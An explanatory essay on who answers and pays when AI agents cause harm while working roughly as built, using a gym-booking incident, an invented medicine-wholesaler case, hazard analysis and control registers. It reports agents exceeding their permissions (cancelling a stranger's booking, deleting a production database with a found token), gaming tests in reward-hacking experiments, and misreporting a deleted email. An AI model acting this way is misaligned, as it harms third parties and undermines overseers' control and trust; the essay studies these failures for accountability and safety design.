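# Liability and accountability when an AI agent works as built and still causes harm

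## What it means for an agent to work correctly and still cause harm

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and acts through software tools with little human intervention. People and firms use agents to book, buy, cancel and pay on their behalf. When an agent causes a loss, the questions are who must explain it and who must pay for it. These are hardest to answer when the agent did more or less what its user asked and nothing obviously broke. A gym booking in Melbourne, which the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on 10 August 2026, is a small case that raises most of the difficulties.

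The user, whom most reports call only Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products. He was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, on Anthropic's Claude model. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), he first asked for a place in a popular class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking software that let it reserve places weeks before the normal window opened. Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the waitlist place of the customer at the top. It then told Andrew that he had moved up to third, and described the cancellation as a test of what the system would allow.

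He told the agent to put the other customer back on the waitlist, but it could not. According to Men's Fitness, the booking system's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, checked permission when someone made a reservation or joined a waitlist, but apparently not when someone cancelled. The agent could therefore remove the customer but not add them back. The customer would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue. In a later message, which appears in The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the agent wrote that a dry run would have been better than a live call.

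The next day, Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice in which it classed the incident as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, and specifically as specification gaming, where an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that some readers doubted the story because Andrew sells AI for a living, and the Directorate's notice itself relies on the ABC's account. However, agents can now do everything described in the story, and it would raise the same questions even if a detail turned out to be wrong.

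### The parts of an agent

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that completes a task by having a language model determine, while the system is running, which actions to take, how many, and in what order. The model has tools (database queries, web requests, email, code execution) and a memory, which holds the conversation so far and any documents the agent has retrieved. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds permissions, which define what the agent may do to which systems.

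Different firms often fill these roles. The model developer, Anthropic in the gym case, trains the underlying model. The system provider builds the agent from a model and tools, which is roughly what OpenClaw's developers did. The deployer uses the agent for its own purposes and is usually an organisation, though in this case it was one man.

An agent carries out a task in a sequence of steps, each with an action, an input and an output. The sequence isn't set in advance, and two runs of the same agent on the same task may differ. Earlier steps also affect later ones. For example, a customer record that the agent fetches early on may end up in an email it sends later, even if fetching the record and sending an email may each be acceptable on their own. Whether a step is acceptable depends on what came before it, so checking each kind of action separately will miss some problems.

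A plain chatbot only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) therefore does not count older chatbots, which respond turn by turn and keep no state, as agents. Current chat assistants are harder to classify because many remember earlier conversations and run tools in a loop. The paper counts them as agents of a minimal kind, based on the role memory and tools play in their behaviour rather than the mere presence of these features. The practical difference for assigning responsibility is that with an agent, no person decides whether to act on the output before it takes effect. If Andrew had been using a chatbot, he would have read a suggestion to cancel a stranger's booking and could have refused.

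### Three senses of "technically correct"

After a loss, somebody will usually claim that the agent did what it was supposed to do. This may mean that the agent followed its instructions, that each component met its specification, or that the agent had permission for each action it took. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another, as the gym agent did.

Andrew asked for a class and got one, so the agent fulfilled his first request. Whether it fulfilled his waitlist request is less clear. In TechSpot's account, he asked about moving to the top of the list but ended up third. In the Men's Fitness account, he asked only about moving higher, which he did. In both versions he asked *whether* it was possible, and a human assistant would probably have answered that question before acting on it.

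The case that the components worked correctly is weaker. An interface that lets one customer cancel another's reservation has a flaw. If the supplier's specification never mentioned cancellations, the software may have conformed to it, but then the specification was defective. The model is harder to judge. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually reject such behaviour, and that Andrew's account did not specify the exact model. If the model was meant to refuse, it also fell short.

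The remaining question is whether the agent had permission. The API accepted the cancellation, but a request is not authorised just because a system accepts it. The agent bypassed the gym's rule on the booking window, and neither Andrew nor the other customer had agreed to the cancellation.

In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a patch-installing agent write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. In this case the organisation had granted the access, but it granted too much and let the agent use it at the request of someone outside the privileged IT group.

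So the gym booking is a poor example of an agent that worked exactly as built. The agent met one request, arguably met the other, and relied on an ordinary security defect to do so.

### Meeting the objective and missing the point

The Directorate illustrates specification gaming with an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime. Security updates require reboots, which reduce uptime, so the agent disables the updates. It has done well by the measure in its instructions, but it has left the system open to attack. This could happen because the instructions measured only uptime, while the owner presumably wanted the system running because it was useful.

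An owner cannot rely on a better instruction to close the gap, because even a long list of prohibitions covers only the harms that somebody thought of. The Directorate recommends clear, constrained objectives with explicit rules about what the agent must not do. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) asks whether Andrew was supposed to request a gym class *without hacking anything*, which no ordinary user would think to do. That is a good objection for someone booking a class, but a weaker one for a firm that runs the same agent on thousands of transactions and has time to list beforehand what must not happen. The Directorate also recommends narrow permissions and human approval for serious actions, which do not depend on guessing the particular shortcut an agent will take.

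### Accidents in which no part fails

Specification gaming is a mismatch between an objective and its purpose. Harm can also come from the way parts interact, even when no single part has failed. Safety engineers knew about this kind of failure, called emergent failure, long before AI agents existed.

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) gives the standard example. A computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer followed this instruction. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the cooling water flow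 stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses this case to distinguish reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part will satisfy its specification over time and under given conditions, and an engineer can establish it for a single valve. Safety is a property of the whole plant, because it depends on what the valve is connected to. The distinction also applies to staff. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that employees may compromise safety while doing their jobs very reliably in pursuit of another goal, such as production.

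Somebody can be at fault even when no component failed. In the reactor case, somebody chose the rule about freezing the controls, apparently without asking what would happen if a fault occurred while the reaction needed more cooling. Leveson places errors of this kind in the design of the system, so they can be traced to its designers.

Researchers disagree about whether the designers could have done better. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads quickly. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, adding backup parts, which tends to make a system more complicated. Engineers can also remove a hazard, loosen the links between parts, or limit the damage without knowing its cause, for example by putting lifeboats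 on a ship.

The dispute bears on responsibility because an accident is harder to excuse if a known method of analysis would have revealed the risk. One candidate is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it would be unsafe for the controller to omit it, get it wrong, or give it at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. In the reactor case, this analysis should identify "hold the cooling water steady" during a reaction as potentially unsafe.

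*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to advanced AI because the method does not assume that something has to break for harm to occur. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. The Directorate now recommends STPA for agents. The two papers give good reasons to look for such hazards, but they do not establish how many an analyst would find before an agent runs.

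Carmakers already have a standard that covers much of this problem. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise because a function's specification or performance was insufficient. It excludes breakdowns, which fall under the ISO 26262 series, and cybersecurity threats, so it would not cover a security hole like the gym's. The standard applies to vehicles, not purchasing software, but it shows that one industry treats meeting the specification as the start of a safety inquiry.

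### Causing, answering and paying

The word "responsible" has several meanings that need separating. To be causally responsible for an outcome is to have contributed to it. In the gym case, Andrew's request, the agent's action and the missing check all contributed. The other customer's place at the head of the queue did too, but nobody would hold that against them, so contributing to a loss is not enough to make someone answerable for it.

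Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a superior. The forum can question and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, he argues, there is only a non-committal supply of information. The gym agent's apology therefore did not make it accountable. The message described what had happened and expressed regret, but no one could do anything to the agent that would count as a consequence for it. The transparency of a complete log would not be enough either, because a forum would still be needed to judge what the log recorded.

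Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It can exist without accountability, and accountability can exist without it. An insurer may pay for an accident it has no duty to justify, and a manager may lose a job over an accident without owing anybody money. Some liability is strict, meaning that it does not depend on proof of fault. Other kinds require fault and often foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable person would have expected that kind of harm. Software is not a legal person, as the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC, and only legal persons can be liable, so the agent itself cannot be. The Next Web lists the remaining candidates as the user, OpenClaw's developers, the company behind the model, and the gym.

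A list like that raises what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no single person seems accountable for it. With agents, the contributions are spread across firms as well as people.

The "responsibility gap" is the claim that there may be no one to hold responsible for what a machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people can no longer predict the behaviour of machines that learn, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents this as a matter of degree, where the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is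 to hold them responsible for what it does.

Someone can be responsible for an agent's action even if nobody could have predicted it. Putting an unpredictable agent to work and giving it access to live systems are both choices, and the person who makes them can know that the agent is unpredictable. On this view, responsibility begins with those choices, before the agent runs. The argument is strong where the deployer had some idea of what might go wrong, and weaker where no one had reason to expect that kind of harm.

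Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, defend a view related to Matthias's. They argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable for as long as they persist, however hard anyone tries. From 15 papers and 27 expert interviews they drew up 20 warning conditions, and they found 17 of them in OpenClaw. Part of their evidence was an incident in which an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer under a made-up human identity. No one could identify that agent's operator, whereas Andrew came forward. The incident shows a real accountability gap, but a rule requiring operators to identify themselves would narrow it, and Nguyen and colleagues allow that accountability may become possible once the arrangement changes.

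### The medicine wholesaler: an invented case

The gym case involved a security hole and a trivial loss. In the following hypothetical case, there is no security hole and more is at stake.

Wholesaler D supplies medicines and uses a purchasing agent from system provider S. S built the agent on a model from developer M and connected it to a forecasting tool from provider T. D tells the agent to cut stock costs by 15% without going below the recorded minimum stock of any product. The agent has permission to cancel orders of up to €50,000. It cancels 40 standing orders, each under that limit, and reaches the target.

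D runs out of one medicine, for which the recorded minimum was zero. Clinic C, a customer of D's, pays €180,000 for emergency supply, and a patient, P, suffers an injury valued at €820,000.

The agent passes all three tests. It met the instruction, since costs fell by 15% and no stock went below its recorded minimum. An empty shelf still meets a recorded minimum of zero. The components from M, S and T all met their specifications. Every cancellation was within the agent's permissions, which D had granted deliberately.

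The incorrect zero in the database became dangerous only once D's instruction made the recorded minimum the sole protection for supply and an agent was looking for stock to cut. A wrong entry is a familiar kind of mistake, and whoever was in charge of the record will have to explain it. The spending limit did not help because it applied to each order separately, so 40 cancellations could total almost €2 million without any of them reaching it.

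The case is specification gaming because the agent followed the wording of the instruction but defeated the evident purpose of a medicine wholesaler's stock. It is also an emergent failure because the combination of the record, the instruction and the limit caused the shortage. C and P bear the two losses, which total €1 million, until someone shifts them to another party.

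## Tracing a harmful result through the chain of decisions

Because every part in the wholesaler's case met its specification, an investigator has to start from the decisions and find out who made each one and who could have changed it. When a machine part breaks and injures someone, by contrast, the investigator can start from the broken part and ask who made it and who maintained it.

### Mapping the decisions

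The first step is to list the actors, including the model developer, the system provider, the suppliers of tools and the deployer. The deployer should appear as several people, since the person who wrote the instruction may never have spoken to the person who keeps the stock records. The agent does not belong on the list because it cannot be held accountable. The trace should still record each of the agent's choices, along with a person who could have stopped it.

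The next step is to list the decisions people made before the run: how the developer trained the model, which tools the provider connected, and what permissions and goal the deployer gave the agent. This list also includes any data already in place that the agent would treat as fact. A second list then covers the decisions the agent made during the run, such as the subgoals it chose, the tools it called and the work it handed to other agents.

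The last step is to record, for each decision, who could have seen the problem and who could have changed the decision. These are often different people. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial on hazard analysis, lists four things a controller needs to control a system: a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. A warehouse worker at D might notice an empty shelf but have no power to reinstate an order. M can retrain its model but cannot see D's stock, so neither M nor the worker could have prevented the shortage alone.

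What someone "could have seen" must be judged by the information available at the time, because almost everything looks visible after a loss. The map does not show whether a person who could have acted should have done so, which is a question for negligence law.

For the wholesaler, the map looks like this.

| Decision | Made by | Who could have seen the problem | Who could have changed it | Malfunction? |
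|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the run** | | | | |
| Train the model to carry out instructions | M | M, but only in general terms | M | No, the model met its specification |
| Supply a tool that forecasts demand | T | T, but only in general terms | T | No, the tool met its specification |
| Connect the model to the tool and to D's orders | S | S, but without knowing D's stock | S | No, the connections worked |
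| Record a minimum stock of zero for the medicine | D's record keeper | D | D | No, the database stored what D entered |
| Ask for a 15% cut, with the recorded minimum as the only limit on stock | D's management | D | D | No, the agent received the instruction as written |
| Allow cancellations of up to €50,000 each, with no limit on the total | D | D and S | D | No, the limit applied to every order |
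| **During the run** | | | | |
| Seek the savings by cancelling standing orders | Agent | D, if someone was following the run | D | No, the plan fitted the instruction |
| Treat the recorded minimum as the amount needed | Agent | D, if someone compared the record with sales | D | No, the agent read the record correctly |
| Cancel 40 orders | Agent | D; each supplier saw only its own order | D | No, every order was under the limit |

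No row contains a malfunction, but one contains a clerical error, a minimum recorded as zero. That error caused harm only in combination with D's instruction.

It also helps to ask which single change would have prevented P's loss. A correct minimum would have, because the agent respected the minimums it found. An instruction to keep every medicine available would also have prevented it. A limit on the total value of cancellations might not have, although its absence is the most conspicuous weakness in the table. The agent would have cancelled fewer orders, but could still have cancelled the one for this medicine.

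Most of the entries point to D, which had both the information and the authority, so D is the obvious party to question first. This does not settle what D owes, or how several firms should divide a loss they all contributed to.

### Where long chains hide the cause

The wholesaler used one agent, but many systems divide the work, so that one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third acts. Guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies describes a scenario in which several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. Because each agent had a limited task, it is difficult to tell which component or design choice caused the error. Fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it even harder to explain the result or assign responsibility.

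Suppose a planning agent decides to clear all overdue invoices. A retrieval agent fetches a supplier's bank details from the newest document that mentions them, which is an old contract that someone scanned last week. An execution agent receives the account details without their source and pays that account. The planner never sees the details at all. Each handoff passes on a result without the information that would give reason to doubt it.

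Some chains also gain actors while the agent is running. The Directorate warns that agents may create sub-agents or follow long lines of delegation that their operators cannot always see. An agent may also choose its tools at run time, and it tends to pick those with persuasive descriptions. Any list of actors the deployer drew up beforehand will then be incomplete, and the missing actor may be a firm the deployer has never heard of.

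Agents can also pass false information along the chain. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, a small coordination flaw makes agents repeatedly hand each other ambiguous tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then fabricate results, which agents downstream accept as true. The agent that causes the visible harm may therefore have acted sensibly on the information it received.

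Several groups have tried to automate the search for the cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forwards, marking where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where one corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges for each whether correcting it would have made the run succeed. A human investigator could follow much the same routine to avoid blaming a step just because the failure became visible there.

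These methods are not yet accurate enough to settle a dispute. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts label the responsible component and the decisive step in each. With a complete record of the run, an automated investigator identified the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without each component's inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator re-run the system raised its accuracy on the step only to 33%. The experts also disagreed at first, more often about the step than about the component. Newer models will probably do better than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

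The two papers use different rules for blame, a deeper difficulty that a better model would not remove. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Liao and colleagues would blame the first agent, because they look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run was recoverable until the checker missed the error. Either rule is reasonable for someone repairing software. But if different firms had supplied the agents, the choice of rule would decide which firm looked guilty.

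Both rules also select a step within the run. In the wholesaler's case, they would probably select the agent's plan or one of its cancellations, since undoing either would have kept the medicine in stock. Neither rule could select the zero or the instruction, because both were in place before the first step.

### Ordinary error and gaps between specifications

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.99^10, or about 90%. For 40 steps it is about 67%. Ordinary errors like these can do a great deal of damage, but there is a wrong step to find, and making the steps more reliable reduces the problem. At 99.9% per step, all ten are right about 99% of the time.

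This arithmetic does not capture what went wrong in the wholesaler case. All 40 cancellations met the standards D had set, so the calculation would give a perfect score to a run that ended with an injured patient. More reliable steps would not have helped, and P would have been better off if the agent had failed to cancel that one order.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Every parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the devices disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

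The device did what its makers intended, and the ferries sailed normally. The rental company apparently did not think about ferries, and the ferry operator had little reason to think about anti-theft devices. No specification covered the two together. The rental company could still have foreseen the result, since a company that rents out cars among islands might well have asked how the device would behave on a ferry.

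The same gap limits what a supplier can prove with test results. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on testing agents and related systems. Conventional testing supports claims about a whole system by testing its components and a limited set of interactions. The review argues that this is too little for agents, whose failures often come from the way planner, memory, tools and users combine. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are also hard to turn into testable requirements. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour remains acceptable over time, compared with 105 on behaviour more generally. A single reviewer chose the papers, and the counts do not measure the quality of the tests. Still, a supplier with many passed component tests has shown less about how the whole agent will behave than it may appear to.

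### Experiments with interacting agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven case studies from a two-week test in early 2026, in which twenty AI researchers talked to AI agents and tried to make them fail. The agents used OpenClaw, the platform from the gym case, with Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had a memory that lasted between conversations, an email account, and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands without restriction.

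In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some searching it proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called "nuclear". The researcher agreed, then confirmed when the agent checked again. The agent wiped its own mail set-up and could no longer read its owner's mail. It reported that the secret email was gone, but the email was still on the mail provider's server.

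The paper asks but does not answer who was at fault: the researcher, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted commands, or the firm that trained the model. A decision map narrows the question considerably. The researcher knew what the reset was, had no authority over the account, and could have stopped it with one word. The owner could not see the exchange in time but could have limited beforehand who gave the agent orders. The confirmation step also worked, but the agent asked the wrong person to confirm.

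In another case, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange of messages, and their alarmed owner shut one of them down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop by telling two agents to answer each other's posts. That exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. The tokens cost little, but nobody had set an end point, and the agents started their own project to design a protocol for coordinating with each other. In related tests, agents also left background programs running indefinitely after requests that had seemed brief.

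Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures occur and did not try to estimate how often. Their participants were trying to cause trouble, the software was immature, and the agents had wider permissions than a careful firm would grant. The agents also resisted some attacks, and one refused to forge an email's sender however the researcher framed the request. Deployers can therefore use the study to decide what to check, but not to estimate a failure rate.

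Measuring how often agents cheat requires a controlled experiment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

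Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A tester who examined the agents one at a time would have missed almost all of this cheating.

Some agents cheated after seeing another agent's cheat, even when a reviewer had rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection, provided they came early. In one comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat that nobody had labelled, while 82% cheated after the same warning about an accepted cheat. Cheating also spread in networks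 of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Unlike the wholesaler's agent, these agents broke an explicit rule, so an investigator would find many wrong steps. But much depended on choices the designer made before the run, and those are more useful to record in a decision map. Some agents read one sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, which was true and looked harmless. Among agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of the 68 who had read it cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who had not. A map should therefore include what each agent could read about the others' work and who decided how to label it.

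The experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, because Vaid gave matched groups of agents different records and compared the results. They are weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use, because most used one OpenAI model and began with a cheat that the experimenter had planted, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. A firm that lets its agents read each other's work still has reason to test them together, though it shouldn't expect 94% of its purchasing agents, for example, to copy another agent's bad habit.

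### Looking for unsafe interactions in advance

People who map decisions after a loss already know where to look. STPA, the hazard analysis that grew out of Leveson's work, is used to find hazards before a loss occurs. Leveson and Thomas describe it in four steps, starting with the losses that people want to avoid rather than the parts that might break.

The first step is to name the losses and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For D, a loss would be a patient who goes without medicine, and the hazard would be too little stock to meet demand before the next delivery. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that stock must cover demand until the next delivery. This differs from D's instruction, which referred to a recorded minimum and did not include demand.

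The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and which information comes back. D's management instructs the agent, the agent changes orders, and the orders change the stock. The agent receives stock levels, recorded minimums and forecasts in return. In the third step, the analyst asks when each action in the diagram would be unsafe. Cancelling a standing order is unsafe if customers still need the medicine and no other delivery is due.

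The last step is to ask why the agent might do this. One possible reason is wrong information, such as a recorded minimum that is too low. D could then require a person to confirm any cancellation that leaves a medicine with no delivery due.

This is easy to do when one already knows about the zero. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the older methods found, plus others. In some comparisons, a real accident had happened that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. These results are encouraging, but Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, and they reported the results in 2018, before today's kind of agent existed. A companion method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), is designed for use after an accident, and the Directorate also recommends it for agents.

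*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the colleague an explanation that reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and reading a calendar and sending an email are harmless on their own.

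The analysis gives two requirements: the agent must tell everyone affected about a change, and it must not reveal private details without the user's permission. Doshi and colleagues turn these into rules about which information may reach which tool and in what order the agent may call its tools. Software outside the agent would enforce the rules, so safety would not depend on the model's judgement. When a program checked a mathematical model of the system, it quickly found ways to leak private data without the rules, but found none once they applied. The program searched only sequences up to a fixed length, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement software for a working agent.

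They chose a calendar agent because a general-purpose agent, they argue, handles such a wide range of tasks that it is difficult to say precisely what safety requires. An analyst can list the ways moving a meeting might hurt someone, but an instruction like "handle my affairs" is too broad for such a list.

The control structure is a problem too. *RL-STPA* (2026) observes that the steps of STPA map neatly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting when the controller has learned its behaviour through training. An agent may also change the structure as it works. According to *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), greater agency can bring changes in strategy, structure and even objectives while the system is running. If an agent recruits a new partner partway through a task, the analyst's earlier diagram no longer describes the system.

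The deployer can limit this, because an agent can recruit partners only if someone has allowed it to. D could confine its agent to a fixed list of tools and a single task, which would keep the analyst's diagram accurate for much longer but make the agent less useful. Doshi and colleagues accept that trade-off, and add that in some high-stakes settings the right amount of autonomy may be very little or none.

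## Naming an owner for every control

Hazard analysis gives a deployer a list of controls, the measures that prevent, detect or limit harm. Each control needs an owner, a named person responsible for keeping it working, with the authority and means to do so. Firms easily skip naming an owner because a control looks finished once software enforces it. A spending limit can block an oversized order without supervision, but someone has to revise the limit when prices double or when the agent starts placing many small orders.

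### How a control decays

Agents can change faster than the controls around them. Boston Consulting Group's *What happens when AI stops asking permission* (2025) describes firms that start with a successful agent of limited scope and then give it more autonomy or new capabilities. These upgrades may not trigger a full review. A limit that suited an agent which only drafted orders may then still apply when the agent starts sending them, although nobody has judged it adequate for the new job.

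Oversight also weakens with time. Nguyen and colleagues used expert interviews to distinguish between people being unable to keep up with a system while it runs and accountability eroding over the long term. The interviews also showed that some practitioners did not know the accountability standards for their work or had never come across them, a condition missing from the literature the team had reviewed. Naming an owner for a control at least settles who has to learn those standards.

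The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the broker Knight Capital shows how much a firm can lose when nobody watches a control. Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old code, which kept sending orders after filling the customers' requests. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders became more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

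Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody was responsible for acting on them. Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency, and its staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Knight's router was not an AI agent, and it malfunctioned, but unread warnings are just as useless when an agent works as built.

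*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a recent case that did involve an AI agent. On 24 April a coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which runs a platform for car rental firms. The agent was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it found a mismatch in its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS lost its production database and the backups. Thirty hours later its founder, Jeremy Crane, was still working to restore service.

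Someone in charge of access tokens would have had reason to check what each token could delete and where people had left copies of it. In a small firm that person might well have been Crane himself, so naming him as the owner would have helped only if he also had time to do the checks.

### What an owner needs

An owner must be able to change the control, and to stop the agent, without first persuading the manager whose target depends on it. The owner also needs to be able to set automatic limits in advance because, as Medsker and Virmani argue on AIhub, autonomous systems act faster than human oversight can intercept. The wholesaler's agent could send 40 cancellations before a manager had opened the email about the first. People can still help afterwards, because a medicine doesn't run out as soon as an order is cancelled. A manager who learned of the cancellation the same day might have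 reordered in time.

The owner also needs evidence that the control works, and a lack of complaints doesn't show much. A limit that has blocked nothing for a year may have had nothing to block, or it may have stopped working. Submitting a test order that the limit should block will show whether it still works.

Such checks take time, and a manager with a full job won't have enough of it to check sixty controls. Since agents also run at night and during holidays, each owner needs a deputy with the same powers. Reviewing each control on a fixed date will catch slow changes such as rising prices. Any change to the agent, its model or its instructions should bring the review forward.

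Owning a control is a different job from owning the business outcome. At D, the head of purchasing owns the outcome, which is lower stock costs with medicines still on the shelf. If the same person owned the list of minimum stocks, the easiest way to reach the 15% target would be to lower the minimums.

Approving individual actions is also a separate job. An approver judges one cancellation on the information available to them. If the list gives a minimum of zero and the approver has no other information, confirming the cancellation is an understandable mistake, and the person to question is the owner of the list. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar separation for programming work, with separate responsibility for starting an action, approving a plan, making a change and deploying it. The aim is to record who answers for each stage as part of normal work,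 so that nobody has to infer it after a failure.

### A control register for the wholesaler

A control register lists each control with its owner. Suppose D draws one up after the loss and adds a column for who looked after each control before the loss.

| Control | Before the loss | Owner (deputy) | What the owner may do alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-stock list | Nobody; the record keeper typed in the entries | Chief pharmacist (senior pharmacist) | Correct a minimum, or bar the agent from a product whose minimum is in doubt | Monthly against sales, and before any new instruction to the agent |
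| Spending limit of €50,000 per order | Finance controller | Finance controller (deputy controller) | Lower the limit or cap the daily total | Quarterly, and when the agent's task changes |
| Cancellation check | Did not exist | Supply manager (duty buyer) | Block any cancellation that leaves a medicine with no delivery due | Monthly, with a test order |
| Stop switch | IT department, which did not follow stock | Operations manager (duty manager) | Stop the agent at once | Monthly drill |
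| Customer complaints | Customer service, with no route to purchasing | Head of customer service (shift leader) | Send reports of shortages directly to the operations manager | Weekly |

The record keeper entered the zero as a clerical task, but nobody owned the minimum-stock list as a control. D had never asked anyone to compare the minimums with sales. While human buyers placed the orders, a wrong minimum probably did little harm, because a buyer who knew that a medicine sold would order it anyway. D's instruction to the agent turned the list into a safeguard, but nobody told the record keeper about the change.

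Before an agent runs, the deployer should ask which records the agent will treat as limits on its actions and who will vouch for them. These records are easy to overlook because nobody built them as controls. A price list or an old table of approved suppliers can become a control without any change to its contents.

The spending limit shows that having an owner is not enough. The finance controller looked after it and it worked, but it was meant to stop large single mistakes and did nothing to keep medicines in stock. An owner has to know which loss the control is supposed to prevent. Knowing that, the finance controller could have said that patients' safety depended on something else.

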